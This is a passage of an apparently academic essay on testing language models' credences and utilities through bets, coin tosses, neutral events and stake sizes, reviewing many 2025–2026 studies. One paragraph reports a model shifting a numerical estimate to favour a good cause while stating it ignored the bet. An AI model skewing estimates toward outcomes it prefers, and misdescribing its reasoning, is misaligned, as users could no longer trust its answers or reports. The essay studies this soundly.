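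The test is very strict. A model fails if one version wins 14 of its 20 comparisons and the next version up wins 13, even if the model still prefers both versions to the statement and no cycle occurs. A version with a higher average utility can also win less often. Against a statement with mean utility 0 and variance 0.5, a version with mean 1 and variance 0.5 wins 84% of the time, but a version with mean 1.2 and variance 1.5 wins only 80% of the time. Many of the failures could therefore be consistent with the utilities that Mazeika and colleagues fitted. Probably not all are, since Ajayi and colleagues report that most winning rates were close to 0 or 1, where a drop is more likely to be a real reversal.

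The test is also lenient in one way, because a model passes if it gives the same answer for all seven versions. Opus 4.6 had the best score, but its average winning rate hardly rose from the worst version to the best. With reasoning, it showed a statistically reliable upward trend in only 58% of the tests. It may have passed some tests only because the changes in wording made no difference to its choice.

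Ajayi and colleagues left out outcomes that can improve only in quantity, presumably including sums of money, so their results don't suggest that a model would rank 90 dollars above 100. Models that reasoned first passed 89% of the tests about lives and species, but only 43% of those about religion and 39% of those about personal freedom. An experimenter who needs prizes can avoid religion and personal freedom.

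In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) examined the probabilities behind 12 models' choices between investment portfolios. Each portfolio had an expected return and a standard deviation, which measures how widely the return varies. The models had to answer without reasoning first. For seven open models, Buchanan and Foster read the logits directly, which are the scores that the software converts into probabilities for the next token. For five closed models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, they estimated the choice probabilities.

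Eleven of the 12 models answered with one of the offered labels at least 90% of the time. Buchanan and Foster call this completeness, but it is much weaker than Savage's requirement that a subject can compare any two acts, since a model with no preference can still output a label. All the models favoured portfolios with a higher return and a lower risk, and most rarely showed cyclic preferences.

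The models did much worse on independence of irrelevant alternatives. Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio that was clearly worse than the first two, which shouldn't change the odds of choosing one of those two over the other. They scored each model from 0 to 1, where 1 means the odds stayed the same. The scores ran from 0.12 for Google's Gemma 4 to 0.92 for the smaller of two Llama 3.1 models from Meta. In a single comparison, a score of 0.12 means the odds changed by a factor of about 15.

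Expected utility theory does not constrain these odds, and a model whose odds fall from 300:1 to 20:1 still prefers the same portfolio. The instability becomes a problem near indifference, where Ramsey's experimenter has to work, because adding a worthless option there can reverse the model's choice.

### A preference or an exercise

Questions about gambles resemble textbook mathematics problems, and a model may calculate an expected value because that looks like the right answer. *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of this with the St. Petersburg game. Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The player wins 2 dollars if this happens on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. Each possible toss adds one dollar to the expected value (½ × 2, then ¼ × 4, and so on), so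 the total is infinite, but people offer only small sums to play.

Huang and colleagues asked 28 models for the most they would pay to play a coin-tossing game. At the more random of two settings, 26 named a finite sum, and the median was 10 dollars, which looks like human caution. They then limited the game to 20 tosses, and 26 of the 28 models bid its expected value, 21 dollars. The shorter game can never pay more than the original, so nobody who wants money should offer more for it. At least eleven models did, because at least half of the 26 had bid 10 dollars or less for the original and all but two models bid 21 dollars for the shorter game.

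These models probably solved the problem when it had a finite answer and otherwise gave a number that sounded reasonable. A ranking of prizes can't explain the bids in both cases. Changing the player's circumstances also affected the bids less than one would expect from a person. Many models changed their bids only slightly or inconsistently when the prompt gave the player 100 or 10,000 dollars, or a low- or high-income job. Asking the models to answer as a human often lowered their bids but didn't change most of these patterns.

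The same worry applies to two of the four axioms that Tak and colleagues tested. For continuity, they offered a choice between 20 dollars for sure and a gamble that paid either 30 dollars or 10, and raised the chance of the 30 dollars in steps of five percentage points. A consistent model should switch to the gamble once and not switch back. For independence, they checked whether a model still ranked two options the same way when the same third option was mixed into both. The models did better when they reasoned first. However, both prompts told the model its goal should be "to maximize your monetary gain", and a simple program with that goal would also have passed. The tests of completeness and transitivity are more informative, since many of those prompts gave no goal and some asked for moral judgements. Models that reasoned first were more consistent on those tests too.

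Training may explain part of this. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, compared 20 models with each other and with human subjects, and found two types. Reasoning models come close to maximising the expected payoff. Their choices depend little on whether the prompt states the chances or lists past results, or on whether it describes the outcomes as gains or losses. Conversational models are less rational and slightly more like people, and their choices do depend on these details. Ge and colleagues also compared related open models, and suggest that training in mathematical reasoning is a key cause of the difference. This supports the idea that reasoning models treat gambles as exercises, although people who study probability may also gamble more consistently while still wanting the money.

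Outcomes without numbers give better evidence on this point. A model that scores well on lotteries may only be doing arithmetic, but it can't use a formula in the prompt to decide whether it prefers a kayak to a shorter government shutdown. The rarity of preference cycles among the outcomes in Mazeika and colleagues' list is therefore harder to explain as arithmetic.

### Money and unknown odds

When Tak and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B no goal and let it reason first, it behaved as if every dollar were worth the same. They assumed that its utility was money raised to a power, and the best-fitting power was about 1. The model also showed little loss aversion in coin tosses with gains and losses of 5 to 14 dollars, weighing a dollar lost about as heavily as a dollar gained.

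These results are what we would expect from a model that computes averages, and they don't extend to goods without a stated price. Tak and colleagues asked the model for the lowest price it would accept for everyday items, such as a mug or an umbrella, and the highest price it would pay for them. Its average selling price was 5.17 dollars and its average buying price was 7.89, whereas people usually ask for more than they would pay. If the model really traded at these prices, an experimenter could sell it an item, buy it back and make about 2.70 dollars each time. These items would therefore be poor prizes for measuring anything else.

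The 12 models that Buchanan and Foster tested were all averse to risk. They described each model by a number β, with the utility of a portfolio equal to

μ − β × (σ² + μ²),

where μ is now the expected return and σ the standard deviation, both in percent. A model with a β of 0 would care only about the expected return. The estimates ran from about 0.003 for Qwen3-8B to 0.011 for Ministral 3, a model of similar size from the French company Mistral. Consider a portfolio with a return of 5 and a standard deviation of 10, and another with a return of 10 and a standard deviation of 30. With a β of 0.003, their utilities are about 4.6 and 7, so Qwen3-8B should take the riskier one. With a β of 0.011, they are about 3.6 and −1, so Ministral 3 should take the safer one.

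Qwen3-4B was nearly risk-neutral while its larger relative was risk-averse. It is hard to say why, because the two studies used different questions and only Qwen3-4B could reason before answering. A utility curve measured with one kind of question may not hold for another.

Tak and colleagues also offered the models a choice between two urns of 50 balls, with a prize for drawing red. One urn held 25 red and 25 black balls, and the prompt didn't give the mixture in the other. Qwen3-4B clearly favoured the urn with known odds, and most of the other models chose it almost every time, far more often than people do. This looks like the caution people show with Ellsberg's urn.

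The design leaves room for other explanations, however, because red was always the winning colour. A model that thought red less likely than black in the unknown urn would make the same choice, and an indifferent model might make it arbitrarily. The experimenter could rule out both explanations by adding a cent to the prize for the unknown urn and repeating the choice with black as the winning colour. If the model still took the known urn both times, its credences in red and black would both have to be below one half, so no single credence in red could explain both choices.

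### Prizes a model can receive

An experimenter can't give a language model money to spend, but can let it choose which tasks it does. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) offered 20 models, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4, two tasks at a time and made each model do the one it chose.

In one experiment, models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as sorting 20 words or 40. They chose the short version more often for tedious tasks such as sorting than for creative ones such as inventing metaphors, and the difference was larger in more capable models. In another experiment, they chose which of two questions to answer, with questions drawn from ten categories. They typically chose the most popular category over the least popular about 97% of the time. Nearly all models liked questions that invited the kind of text they wrote when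 free to write anything, and avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. More capable models had stronger preferences and fewer cycles, as Mazeika and colleagues had found with descriptions alone.

Wang and colleagues argue that having to do the task gives the model a stake in its choice, much as real payoffs do in experiments on people. Real payoffs work for people because they care which one they get. For a model, having to do the task shows only that the choice has the consequence described in the prompt. That is still an improvement on promising the model a kayak, which it would never receive. Such tasks could also serve as prizes in a gamble. The experimenter could offer the model one question to answer if p is true and another if p is false, and then ask the one that applies. Because neither prize is a sum of money, the model would have no amounts to calculate with.

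A stronger test is whether a model will work for an outcome it prefers. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first measured how seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, ranked policies and saving various lives. Utilities fitted to the models' choices predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, technical failure reports and translations for a competition. If the work won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Other models judged the work without knowing which outcome was at stake.

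Excluding ties, work done for the high-ranked outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). The models could have done better, because they produced the better piece 76.8% of the time when told how important it was to perform well. The sponsor did have some effect, since when the winning entry would fund something harmful, their work lost more often than it won against work with no sponsor.

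Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices don't show that the preferred outcomes motivate a model. That is probably right for these tasks, but beliefs could explain the result too. An agent's expected gain from working harder is the utility of the outcome multiplied by how much it thinks the extra effort will improve its chance of winning. If a model thought the improvement was close to zero, even an outcome it valued highly would give it little reason to try harder. The experiment didn't measure how much the models thought extra effort would help.

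The result matters most for methods that rely on the subject's effort, such as de Finetti's scoring rule. A model that reliably chooses 100 dollars over 10 might not forecast more carefully when the prompt attaches a penalty to its forecast.

### Coherence as evidence of values

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models have values "in a meaningful sense", partly because the models' choices are coherent. They could also predict a model's utilities from its internal activity, more accurately in larger models. When they asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models' answers matched the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

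Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, had already questioned this way of describing agents. They argue that a rational agent does not need preferences that fit a single utility function, and that expected utility theory gives little information about what an AI system will do. An agent can leave some options unranked and still avoid exploitation. They would rather study how a system works and what pressures shaped it, and they think developers could build useful systems with preferences that are coherent only within a particular task.

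They also point out that choices can't identify a utility function without assumptions about how the agent chooses. Someone who pursues her goals with occasional mistakes can make the same choices as someone with the opposite goals who systematically acts against them. We rule out the second description for an ordinary person by relying on common sense about people, which is a less reliable guide to a language model.

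The two positions conflict less than they seem to. A utility function may summarise a model's answers to one kind of question very well and still predict poorly what it does elsewhere, as with the seven models that ranked outcomes consistently but didn't work harder for the ones they ranked higher. But the choices between real tasks suggest that a model's preferences remain at least partly coherent when it has to carry out what it picks.

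The newest OpenAI and Anthropic models whose preferences these studies measured are GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, so the results don't cover the strongest models of late 2026. If the trends that Mazeika and Wang found continue, newer models should have fewer cycles, but the results from Ajayi and colleagues are a reason not to assume this.

An experimenter can measure a credence with only a few prizes, so he doesn't need to know whether a model has a coherent ranking of 500 outcomes. Davidson and colleagues needed six sums of money, and Savage's comparison of events needs two prizes. For a language model, the experimenter should check that it ranks the prizes consistently in the role, wording and reasoning mode that he will use for the bets.

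## Looking for a neutral event with a language model

Once a language model ranks a few prizes consistently, Ramsey's experimenter needs an event to which the model gives a credence of exactly one half and which doesn't itself affect the model's preferences. An alternative that doesn't require such an event is to estimate the model's credences and utilities together from many choices between gambles. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, tried such a method on simulated agents with known credences and utilities. It recovered how reliably the agents chose the better option, but it determined their credences and utilities only weakly, because an error in one could offset an error in the other. Helzner then applied it to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with about 300 choices per setting. The credences had at least 64 unknowns and the design gave only 29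 independent comparisons, so more answers to the same questions couldn't have determined them.

No published study seems to have given a language model Ramsey's exchange test, so nobody knows which models would pass. Smolin and Wilder offered bets on only one side, and in Tak and colleagues' urn experiment, only red could win.

The closest experiment is the "donation bet" in *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein et al., 2026), which asked a range of models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The prompt said that the user would donate to a good cause if the estimate was above a threshold and to a bad cause otherwise, or the reverse. Most models' estimates depended on whether a high or low estimate would benefit the good cause. In one case, the good cause would receive the donation if the estimate was below 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 first estimated 54 million,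 then lowered its estimate to 36 million, even though it wrote that it was ignoring the bet.

This experiment swaps the prizes, as Ramsey's test does, but the model decides the outcome itself instead of choosing between two bets. The result is a good reason not to let a model decide the coin toss. Betley and colleagues also asked models to break ties at random between two leisure activities. GPT models, Gemini models and some Claude models tended to pick the activity they had said they preferred.

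### The checks

Suppose the event is a coin landing heads and the prizes are 100 dollars and nothing. Ramsey's axiom then becomes four steps.

| Step | The model chooses between | It passes if |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Rank the prizes | 100 dollars, or nothing | it takes the 100 dollars, whichever comes first in the prompt |
| 2. Compare each prize with itself | 100 dollars and the coin lands heads, or 100 dollars and it lands tails; then the same with nothing | it has no preference in either case |
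| 3. Exchange the prizes | 100 dollars if heads and nothing if tails, or nothing if heads and 100 dollars if tails | it has no preference |
| 4. Repeat | the same offers with 60 and 10 dollars, and with other pairs | it passes every time |

Without step 1, a model that, like the Zen monk, didn't care about money would pass all the other steps. Betley and colleagues mention that their own tests have the same gap, because a model may show no bias only because it values both outcomes equally.

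Step 2 tests neutrality. Ben would fail it, although he passes step 3 because his credences and values cancel out. A bookmaker can't offer the comparison in step 2, but a prompt can include "100 dollars, and the coin lands tails" as easily as any bet. A model's failure at step 2 is harmless if heads adds the same amount of value to every prize.

If the model also passes step 3, it follows from Ramsey's proof that its credence in heads is one half. Ramsey only assumed that every pair of prizes would give the same result, so step 4 tests this.

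### A coin the prompt declares fair

The easiest candidate is a coin that the prompt describes as fair. The prompt then supplies the probability, and any model that acts on that number will pass step 3, as would a short program that multiplied each sum by its stated chance. This makes Ramsey's axiom easy to satisfy, but the test now measures whether the model follows a stated number. It also brings back the assumption that subjects' credences match the odds they are told, which Davidson, Siegel and Suppes criticised in the Harvard experiment.

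That may not matter if the experimenter only wants to build a utility scale. Ramsey needs the model to act on a credence of one half, wherever the model got it. But models don't always act on the chances in the prompt. The blogger kosti, in *Heuristics when LLMs play a betting game*, told several models that a fair die had 1,024 sides. They could bet on a prime number, with a payout of 50, or on any other number, with a payout that kosti varied. Since 172 of the numbers are prime, the chance of a prime is about 17%, and the bets are equally good when the other payout is about 10. When kosti asked the models for the chance directly, they all came close. Yet Claude Sonnet 4, choosing without written reasoning, bet against a prime unless the payout for that bet was below about 0.005, which is the break-even point if the chance of a prime is about one in 10,000.

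Another problem is that a model may favor the word "heads" or "tails", and which one it favors can depend on the language. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that one model, asked 200 times for a random coin flip, answered "heads" 85% of the time. For *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), Zheng, Zhang and colleagues asked seven models to simulate a fair toss 50 times in each of four languages. GPT 5.1 gave heads 84% of the time in English but 54% in Chinese. Qwen 3.6 Plus gave heads 32% of the time in English and 74% in Chinese. Claude Sonnet 4.6 nearly always answered "tails" in English and "heads" in French.

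None of this shows that a model expects heads or wants it. Someone who always calls heads may still think the coin is fair. But a model also places its bets in words, so a habit of producing the word "heads" could easily carry over into its bets. A model that prefers to bet on heads may just favour the word, without expecting heads or valuing it more.

*Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that a prompt could make the coin toss neutral just by adding that the model doesn't care how the coin lands. Ren and colleagues told five open models to choose between two investment funds for a user who liked or disliked risk and had no colour preference. Changing the user from disliking to liking risk raised the probability of choosing the more volatile fund by 95 percentage points when that fund had a vivid brochure and the stable one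 a muted brochure. When the colours were swapped, the effect fell to 69.5 points. Three of the models accounted for nearly all of the difference. Qwen3-32B and Gemma-2-27B showed large differences even though they correctly reported at least 97% of the time that the user had no colour preference.

### A digit the model cannot know

The experimenter could instead write down a long number, keep it unpublished, and offer the model bets on whether its last digit is even. The prompt would give no probability, so a credence of one half would have to come from the model. The experimenter could also settle the bet honestly afterwards.

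But a model may assign higher probability to some hidden numbers than to others. The model that favoured heads also gave 7 in 97% of its answers when asked for a random number from 1 to 10, and 42 in 78% when the range was 1 to 100. If it guessed the experimenter's number in the same way, it would bet on odd in the smaller range and on even in the larger one. When told not to pick 42, it most often picked 37. Models from five other families favoured 73, 47, 53, 42 and 1 in the larger range, four of which are odd.

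These favourites seem to come partly from the training that turns a raw model into an assistant, since *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) reports that instruction tuning "installs and sharpens" them. *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (2025) found that their strength also varies with the language of the prompt. Turning off written reasoning doesn't remove them. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026), Qwen3-8B answered 42 every time when it had to reply immediately.

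A long number from a physical random source would give the model less reason to guess. However, if the prompt says that every digit was equally likely, using a digit is no different from using a coin whose probabilities the prompt states.

The digit also has to satisfy Ramsey's second axiom, under which all neutral propositions with a credence of one half are interchangeable. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) describes a case from Ellsberg in which people violate this axiom. Most people are indifferent between betting on red and betting on black, both for an urn with 50 balls of each colour and for an urn with an unknown mixture, so each urn passes the exchange test. Yet many people would rather bet on the known urn, whichever colour wins. The experimenter should therefore also offer the model a choice between winning 100 dollars on an even digit and winning 100 dollars on heads, and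 then repeat the choice with an odd digit. The models that Tak and colleagues tested mostly favoured known odds, so they might well prefer the coin both times, in which case the digit couldn't replace it.

### A die marked with syllables

A prompt can describe a die marked with ZOJ and ZEJ, like the one at Stanford, without stating a probability. The model can still work one out by counting faces.

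Those two syllables are a poor choice for a model because they have been in print since the 1950s, and its training data may include accounts of the experiment. New ones are easy to make up, but a model can still favour a string that means nothing to people. Zheng and colleagues replaced the letters of multiple-choice options with random strings and told the models to choose at random, but the choices were still uneven. In one task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose one string 84% of the time, and Grok 4 Fast chose a different one 56% of the time. When the options had letters but were otherwise empty, most models favoured C.

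Using a new pair of syllables for every question would stop one favourite from dominating the results, but it could also hide the model's preferences. If the experimenter assigned the syllables to sides at random, a model that always bet on the syllable it preferred would choose each side about half the time, even though it was never indifferent.

The experimenter could check that the test can detect a leaning by planting one. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) describes a prompt that would be easy to adapt. It introduces two invented currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas, and says that people prefer 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas. Another version reverses the names. A similar prompt could say that people like to win on one of the syllables. If the model still seemed indifferent, either the hint had no effect or the test was not sensitive enough to detect the leaning.

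The die with fresh syllables looks like the best of the three candidates to start with. It avoids a stated probability and the familiar words, and the experimenter can test each pair of syllables before using it.

### Why choosing each side half the time is not enough

Steps 2 and 3 require the model to have no preference, but a forced choice records only which option it picked. An experimenter might ask the question many times, with the options in each order equally often, and count the model as indifferent if it picks each option 50% of the time. But a model that always picks the first option would also meet this test, whatever the bets were.

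This is a realistic case. Buchanan and Foster offered 12 models a choice between a portfolio and the same portfolio under another label. Nine of the models put at least 95% of the probability, on average, on one of the two labels. Nobody could prefer one option to the other, so most models show indifference by strongly favoring one label, which also gives 50% after balancing the order. We can't tell from this rate whether a model falls back on position because the options are equally good or never considers the options at all.

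To test whether a model is indifferent between betting on heads and betting on tails, the experimenter can add a dollar to the prize for heads, and then to the prize for tails instead. If the model was indifferent, it should choose whichever bet has the extra dollar. If the extra dollar doesn't change how often the model chooses each bet, the test has failed.

A model that always picks the larger sum would also pass this check, so the experimenter needs a control in which the larger sum is the worse bet. For example, the model could choose between 101 dollars if a die lands on six and 100 dollars if it lands on anything else. The table gives the share of choices each kind of model would make, with the order of the bets balanced.

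| The model | Bets on heads, no bonus | Bets on heads, bonus on heads | Bets on heads, bonus on tails | Bets on the six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always takes the first option | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| answers at random | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| always takes the larger sum | 50% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| is indifferent about the coin and wants money | 50% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The bonus also limits the range of the credence. Suppose the model chooses 101 dollars on tails over 100 on heads, and 101 on heads over 100 on tails. If the extra dollar is worth as much to it as each of the others, its credence in heads is between 100/201 and 101/201, or roughly 0.498 and 0.502.

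Mazeika and colleagues ran a test close to a bonus check. GPT-4o chose option A when they offered it 3,000 dollars or a car, and it still chose A when they swapped the two. With 10,000 dollars it took the money in both orders, and with 1,000 it took the car. They concluded that it was using "always pick A" to express indifference. Its choices at 1,000 and 10,000 dollars show that it was reading the options, but those sums are so far apart that many amounts between them could be the one it finds exactly as good as the car.

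Real choice rates show that taking a gamble 50% of the time is neither sufficient nor necessary for indifference. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports how often models took a gamble over a sure sum. GPT-4o mini took the gamble 57% of the time when the two had equal expected value, but this is weak evidence of indifference because it also took the gamble 54% of the time when the gamble was worth less. GPT-5 nano took the gamble 99.9% of the time when it had the higher expected value, 0.2% when it had the lower, and 14% when the two were equal. It may be slightly averse to risk, or it may be indifferent and usually break ties in favour of the sure sum. Distinguishing these explanations would require adding a small bonus to the gamble.

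A rate of 50% is more informative when the rate passes through it as the offer changes. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) defines a model's price for an inconvenience, such as a long walk, as the payment at which it accepts half the time. If the acceptance rate climbs from near zero to near one as the payment rises, the model is clearly responding to the payment, and that price is a reasonable estimate of where it is indifferent.

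These checks are still needed when the model can declare itself indifferent. When *Mind the Gap* (2026) allowed 24 models to answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends", between 48% and 100% of each model's stated preferences were neutral. A forced choice hides these answers, so the extra options are worth including. But models don't reliably report their own neutrality. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) examined answers that 12 models had described as random or as having no basis. On one set of questions about stereotypes, these answers followed the content of an option 59% to 82% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% expected by chance.

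### How many answers it takes

Suppose a model really bets on heads 55% of the time. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference from 50%, at the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent answers has to be about

[(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / 0.05]² ≈ 780.

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. A rate of 60% would take about 190 answers to detect, and a rate of 51% nearly 20,000. In the coin tosses that Zheng and colleagues collected, GPT 5.1's 54% heads in Chinese came from only 50 answers, so it is compatible with any true rate from about 40% to 67%.

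The bonus check needs far fewer answers, because the bonus should change the rate a lot. If it raises the rate from 50% to 90%, about 20 answers with the bonus and 20 without are enough.

A habit of choosing by position makes small leanings harder to find. Suppose a model bets on heads 90% of the time when heads is the first option and 14% of the time when it is second. The average over both orders is 52%, which would take nearly 5,000 answers to distinguish from 50%. With an open model, the experimenter can avoid this problem by reading the logits, as Buchanan and Foster did. For each order, they subtracted the second option's logit from the first's, then halved the difference between the two results. In this example, the gaps are about 2.2 with heads first and 1.8 with tails first, so the corrected gap is 0.2 in favour of heads. Without the position habit, the model would bet on heads 55%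 of the time. Asking for reasoning before the answer made the habit stronger in all four small models that Buchanan and Foster tried.

Even a corrected rate of 55% can mean different things for different models. In their portfolio task, a gap of 0.2 corresponds to about 0.14 percentage points of expected return for Gemma 4, but to about 5 points for the smaller Llama 3.1 model, whose choices depend much less on returns. The experimenter should therefore report both the rate without a bonus and how large a bonus it takes to change the model's choice.

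The answers also have to be independent. At a temperature of zero, where the software always picks the most probable token, repeating one prompt 780 times produces little more than 780 copies of one answer. At higher temperatures the answers are separate draws, but they still show only how the model responds to that wording.

### What remains unverifiable

By Ramsey's definition, a neutral proposition makes no difference to any outcome, but the experimenter can compare only the outcomes he has sampled. For a scale with six sums of money, like the one at Stanford, he can test all of them, with six comparisons of a prize with itself and 15 pairs to exchange. These tests would be enough for Sobel, who required neutrality only towards the prizes being compared. If the experimenter uses a 5% significance level for each of the 15 pairs and the tests are independent, a perfectly neutral model has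 about a 54% chance of failing at least one, so he needs a stricter level.

It wouldn't cover a seventh prize, or the same prizes in another language or role. The coin tosses show how much the language alone can matter. The experimenter also can't establish exact indifference, because a smaller bonus might always reveal a preference too slight to detect with a dollar.

Another weakness is that step 2 uses the wording "100 dollars, and the coin lands heads", while the bet in step 3 is worded "100 dollars if the coin lands heads". These describe the same outcome when the coin lands heads, but the model may value them differently because the wording differs. It could then pass step 2 and still have a preference about how the coin lands whenever it has a bet on it, and its bets could look exactly like those of a model with a credence of one half.

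## Small stakes offered to a language model

De Finetti's method requires small stakes, though it needs neither a neutral coin nor a utility scale. A bet is small for a person if it is a small fraction of what she owns. A language model owns nothing unless the prompt gives it something, and nobody pays its winnings, so it is unclear what would count as a small bet.

An experimenter can still ask how a model's choices vary with the sums in the prompt. De Finetti's assumption then splits into three claims:

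- The model's value for money is linear over the range of the bets.
- Its betting quotient doesn't change with the stake.
- It has nothing else riding on the event.

If utility is linear in money, the quotient is steady, but a steady quotient doesn't show that utility is linear. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.5 in E, and its utility is the square root of whatever sum the prompt offers. A ticket pays S if E happens. The model values the ticket the same as a sure sum P when √P = 0.5 × √S, so P is a quarter of S at every stake. Small stakes don't help, because an agent with no wealth starts at zero, and the square root curve isn't close to linear over any range that starts there. If the prompt gives the model some savings, and the model counts them, small stakes bring the quotient close to the credence. The table shows P per dollar of payout.

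| Savings in the prompt | Payout of 10 dollars | Payout of 100 | Payout of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 100 dollars | 0.494 | 0.457 | 0.366 |
| 1,000 dollars | 0.499 | 0.494 | 0.457 |

The experimenter can tell these cases apart by offering the same bet at several stakes and several levels of savings. A model with linear value gives 0.5 for every combination. A model that has the square-root curve and ignores its savings gives 0.25 for every combination, which looks like a steady credence of 0.25. Offering a ticket on not-E would again expose the mistake, because the model will also price that ticket at a quarter of the payout.

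### From 10 dollars to 10 million

Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, varied the stake but not the savings. The models chose between a sure sum and a gamble with equal chances of a low or high prize. At the smallest stake, the gamble paid $5 or $15, and the sure sums rose from $5 to $15 in 25-cent steps. At the largest stake, every amount was a million times bigger. The researchers asked each question 50 times.

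The smallest gamble amounts to 5 dollars for certain plus a ticket that pays another 10 half the time. If a model finds it as good as 9.50 for sure, it values the ticket at 4.50, so its betting quotient is 0.45. Converted in this way, their results are approximately:

| Model | Quotient at a payout of 10 dollars | Quotient at a payout of 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.45 | 0.35 |
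| Claude Opus 5 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick | 0.46 to 0.54 | 0.46 to 0.54 |

Small stakes worked as de Finetti expected for GPT-5.6 Sol, but for Gemini and the two Claude models they reduced the error without removing it. A person with logarithmic utility would have a quotient of 0.45 at a payout of 10 dollars only if her total wealth were about 15 dollars. An experimenter who used Opus 5's small bets to measure its credence in rain could therefore be wrong by five percentage points. We don't know whether a payout of one dollar would give a more accurate measurement.

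Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that the four models may be reproducing a human pattern from their training data, since people also become more cautious as stakes rise. Or training may have taught the models to be more cautious when more is at stake. Neither explanation requires a model to have a utility curve for money, and the experiment doesn't separate a dislike of risk from each extra dollar being worth less.

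The quotient also depended on who would receive the tokens. In another experiment, the prize was 20 tokens or nothing, again with equal chances. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, chose as if this gamble were worth 9.60 tokens (a quotient of 0.48) when playing for itself, but only 7.76 (0.39) when playing for a person. Some prompts added that the tokens would determine how many processor cores the model received, or how much money a person received. Eight of the nine models responded to at least one of these additions, nearly always by choosing more cautiously, while GPT-5.6 Sol responded to none. So stakes can affect a model's choices even if they exist only in the prompt.

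Stakes offered to a language model sometimes have too little effect. Suppose a model scores 1 for a correct answer, loses λ for a wrong one and gets 0 for abstaining. Answering is worthwhile only if the model's credence in its answer is above λ/(1 + λ), which is 50% when the penalty is 1 and 90% when it is 9. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models' stated confidence hardly changed as the penalty rose, but they kept answering hard questions and their scores fell well below zero. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) describes another study in which frontier models abstained more as the penalty grew, but not in the way that would have maximised their reward.

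A model's betting quotient could be the same at 10 dollars and at 10 million only because its answers don't depend on the amounts. To rule this out, the experimenter should also change the odds while keeping the payout fixed, and check that the model's choices change.

### Savings and past failures

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) come closest to a test of wealth in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*. They offered models a series of nine contracts to write Python functions. A correct function earned a dollar and an incorrect one cost a dollar. For each contract, the model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. The prompt included its running total profit.

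For each level of profit w, Barkan and colleagues found the stated chance t that best separated the contracts a model accepted from those it declined. At that chance the model should be indifferent, so

t × u(w + 1) + (1 − t) × u(w − 1) = u(w).

If u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1, a threshold t of 0.6 when the model has made no profit means that losing a dollar has a utility of −1.5. If utility were linear in money, t would be 0.5 at every level of profit. The models kept closely to their thresholds, and all were risk-averse at every level of profit. For most, the aversion was roughly constant but weaker when they were more than 2 dollars down.

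These curves are probably weak evidence of how the models value money. The prompt included an instruction to decline any contract they weren't confident of completing, which alone would push the threshold above one half. A threshold of 0.6 at every level would also imply that each dollar is worth two thirds as much as the one before. An agent with that curve would refuse an even chance of losing 2 dollars or winning any sum, however large. A rule of accepting only contracts with at least a 60% chance of success explains the same choices much more simply.

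The effect of profit also can't be separated from the effect of experience, since a model that was 3 dollars down had failed at least three times. Barkan and colleagues calculated the utilities by treating the stated chances as credences, so nobody can use them to check whether the stated chances *are* the model's credences. A cleaner test would offer the same bet on the same event in prompts that differ only in starting savings.

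### Other interests in the event

It is harder to rule out that the model cares about the event apart from the bet. *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) asked models to bet on whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have revenue of at least 100 billion dollars in 2027. Several of the models came from OpenAI and Google, which owns DeepMind. There is no evidence that these models care about their makers' revenue. But if one did, its prices could be coherent and wrong at every stake, like those of the shareholder betting on a merger.

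The experimenter can check for a particular interest, for example by telling the model that it owns shares in the company, then that it has bet against them, and seeing whether its price for a small ticket changes. This would show how the model responds to an interest he has described, but not whether it had one beforehand. He could add that it has no other stake in the event, but a similar assurance about colours didn't stop colours from influencing the models that chose investment funds. He also can't test for an interest he hasn't thought of.

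### Letting the model choose the stake

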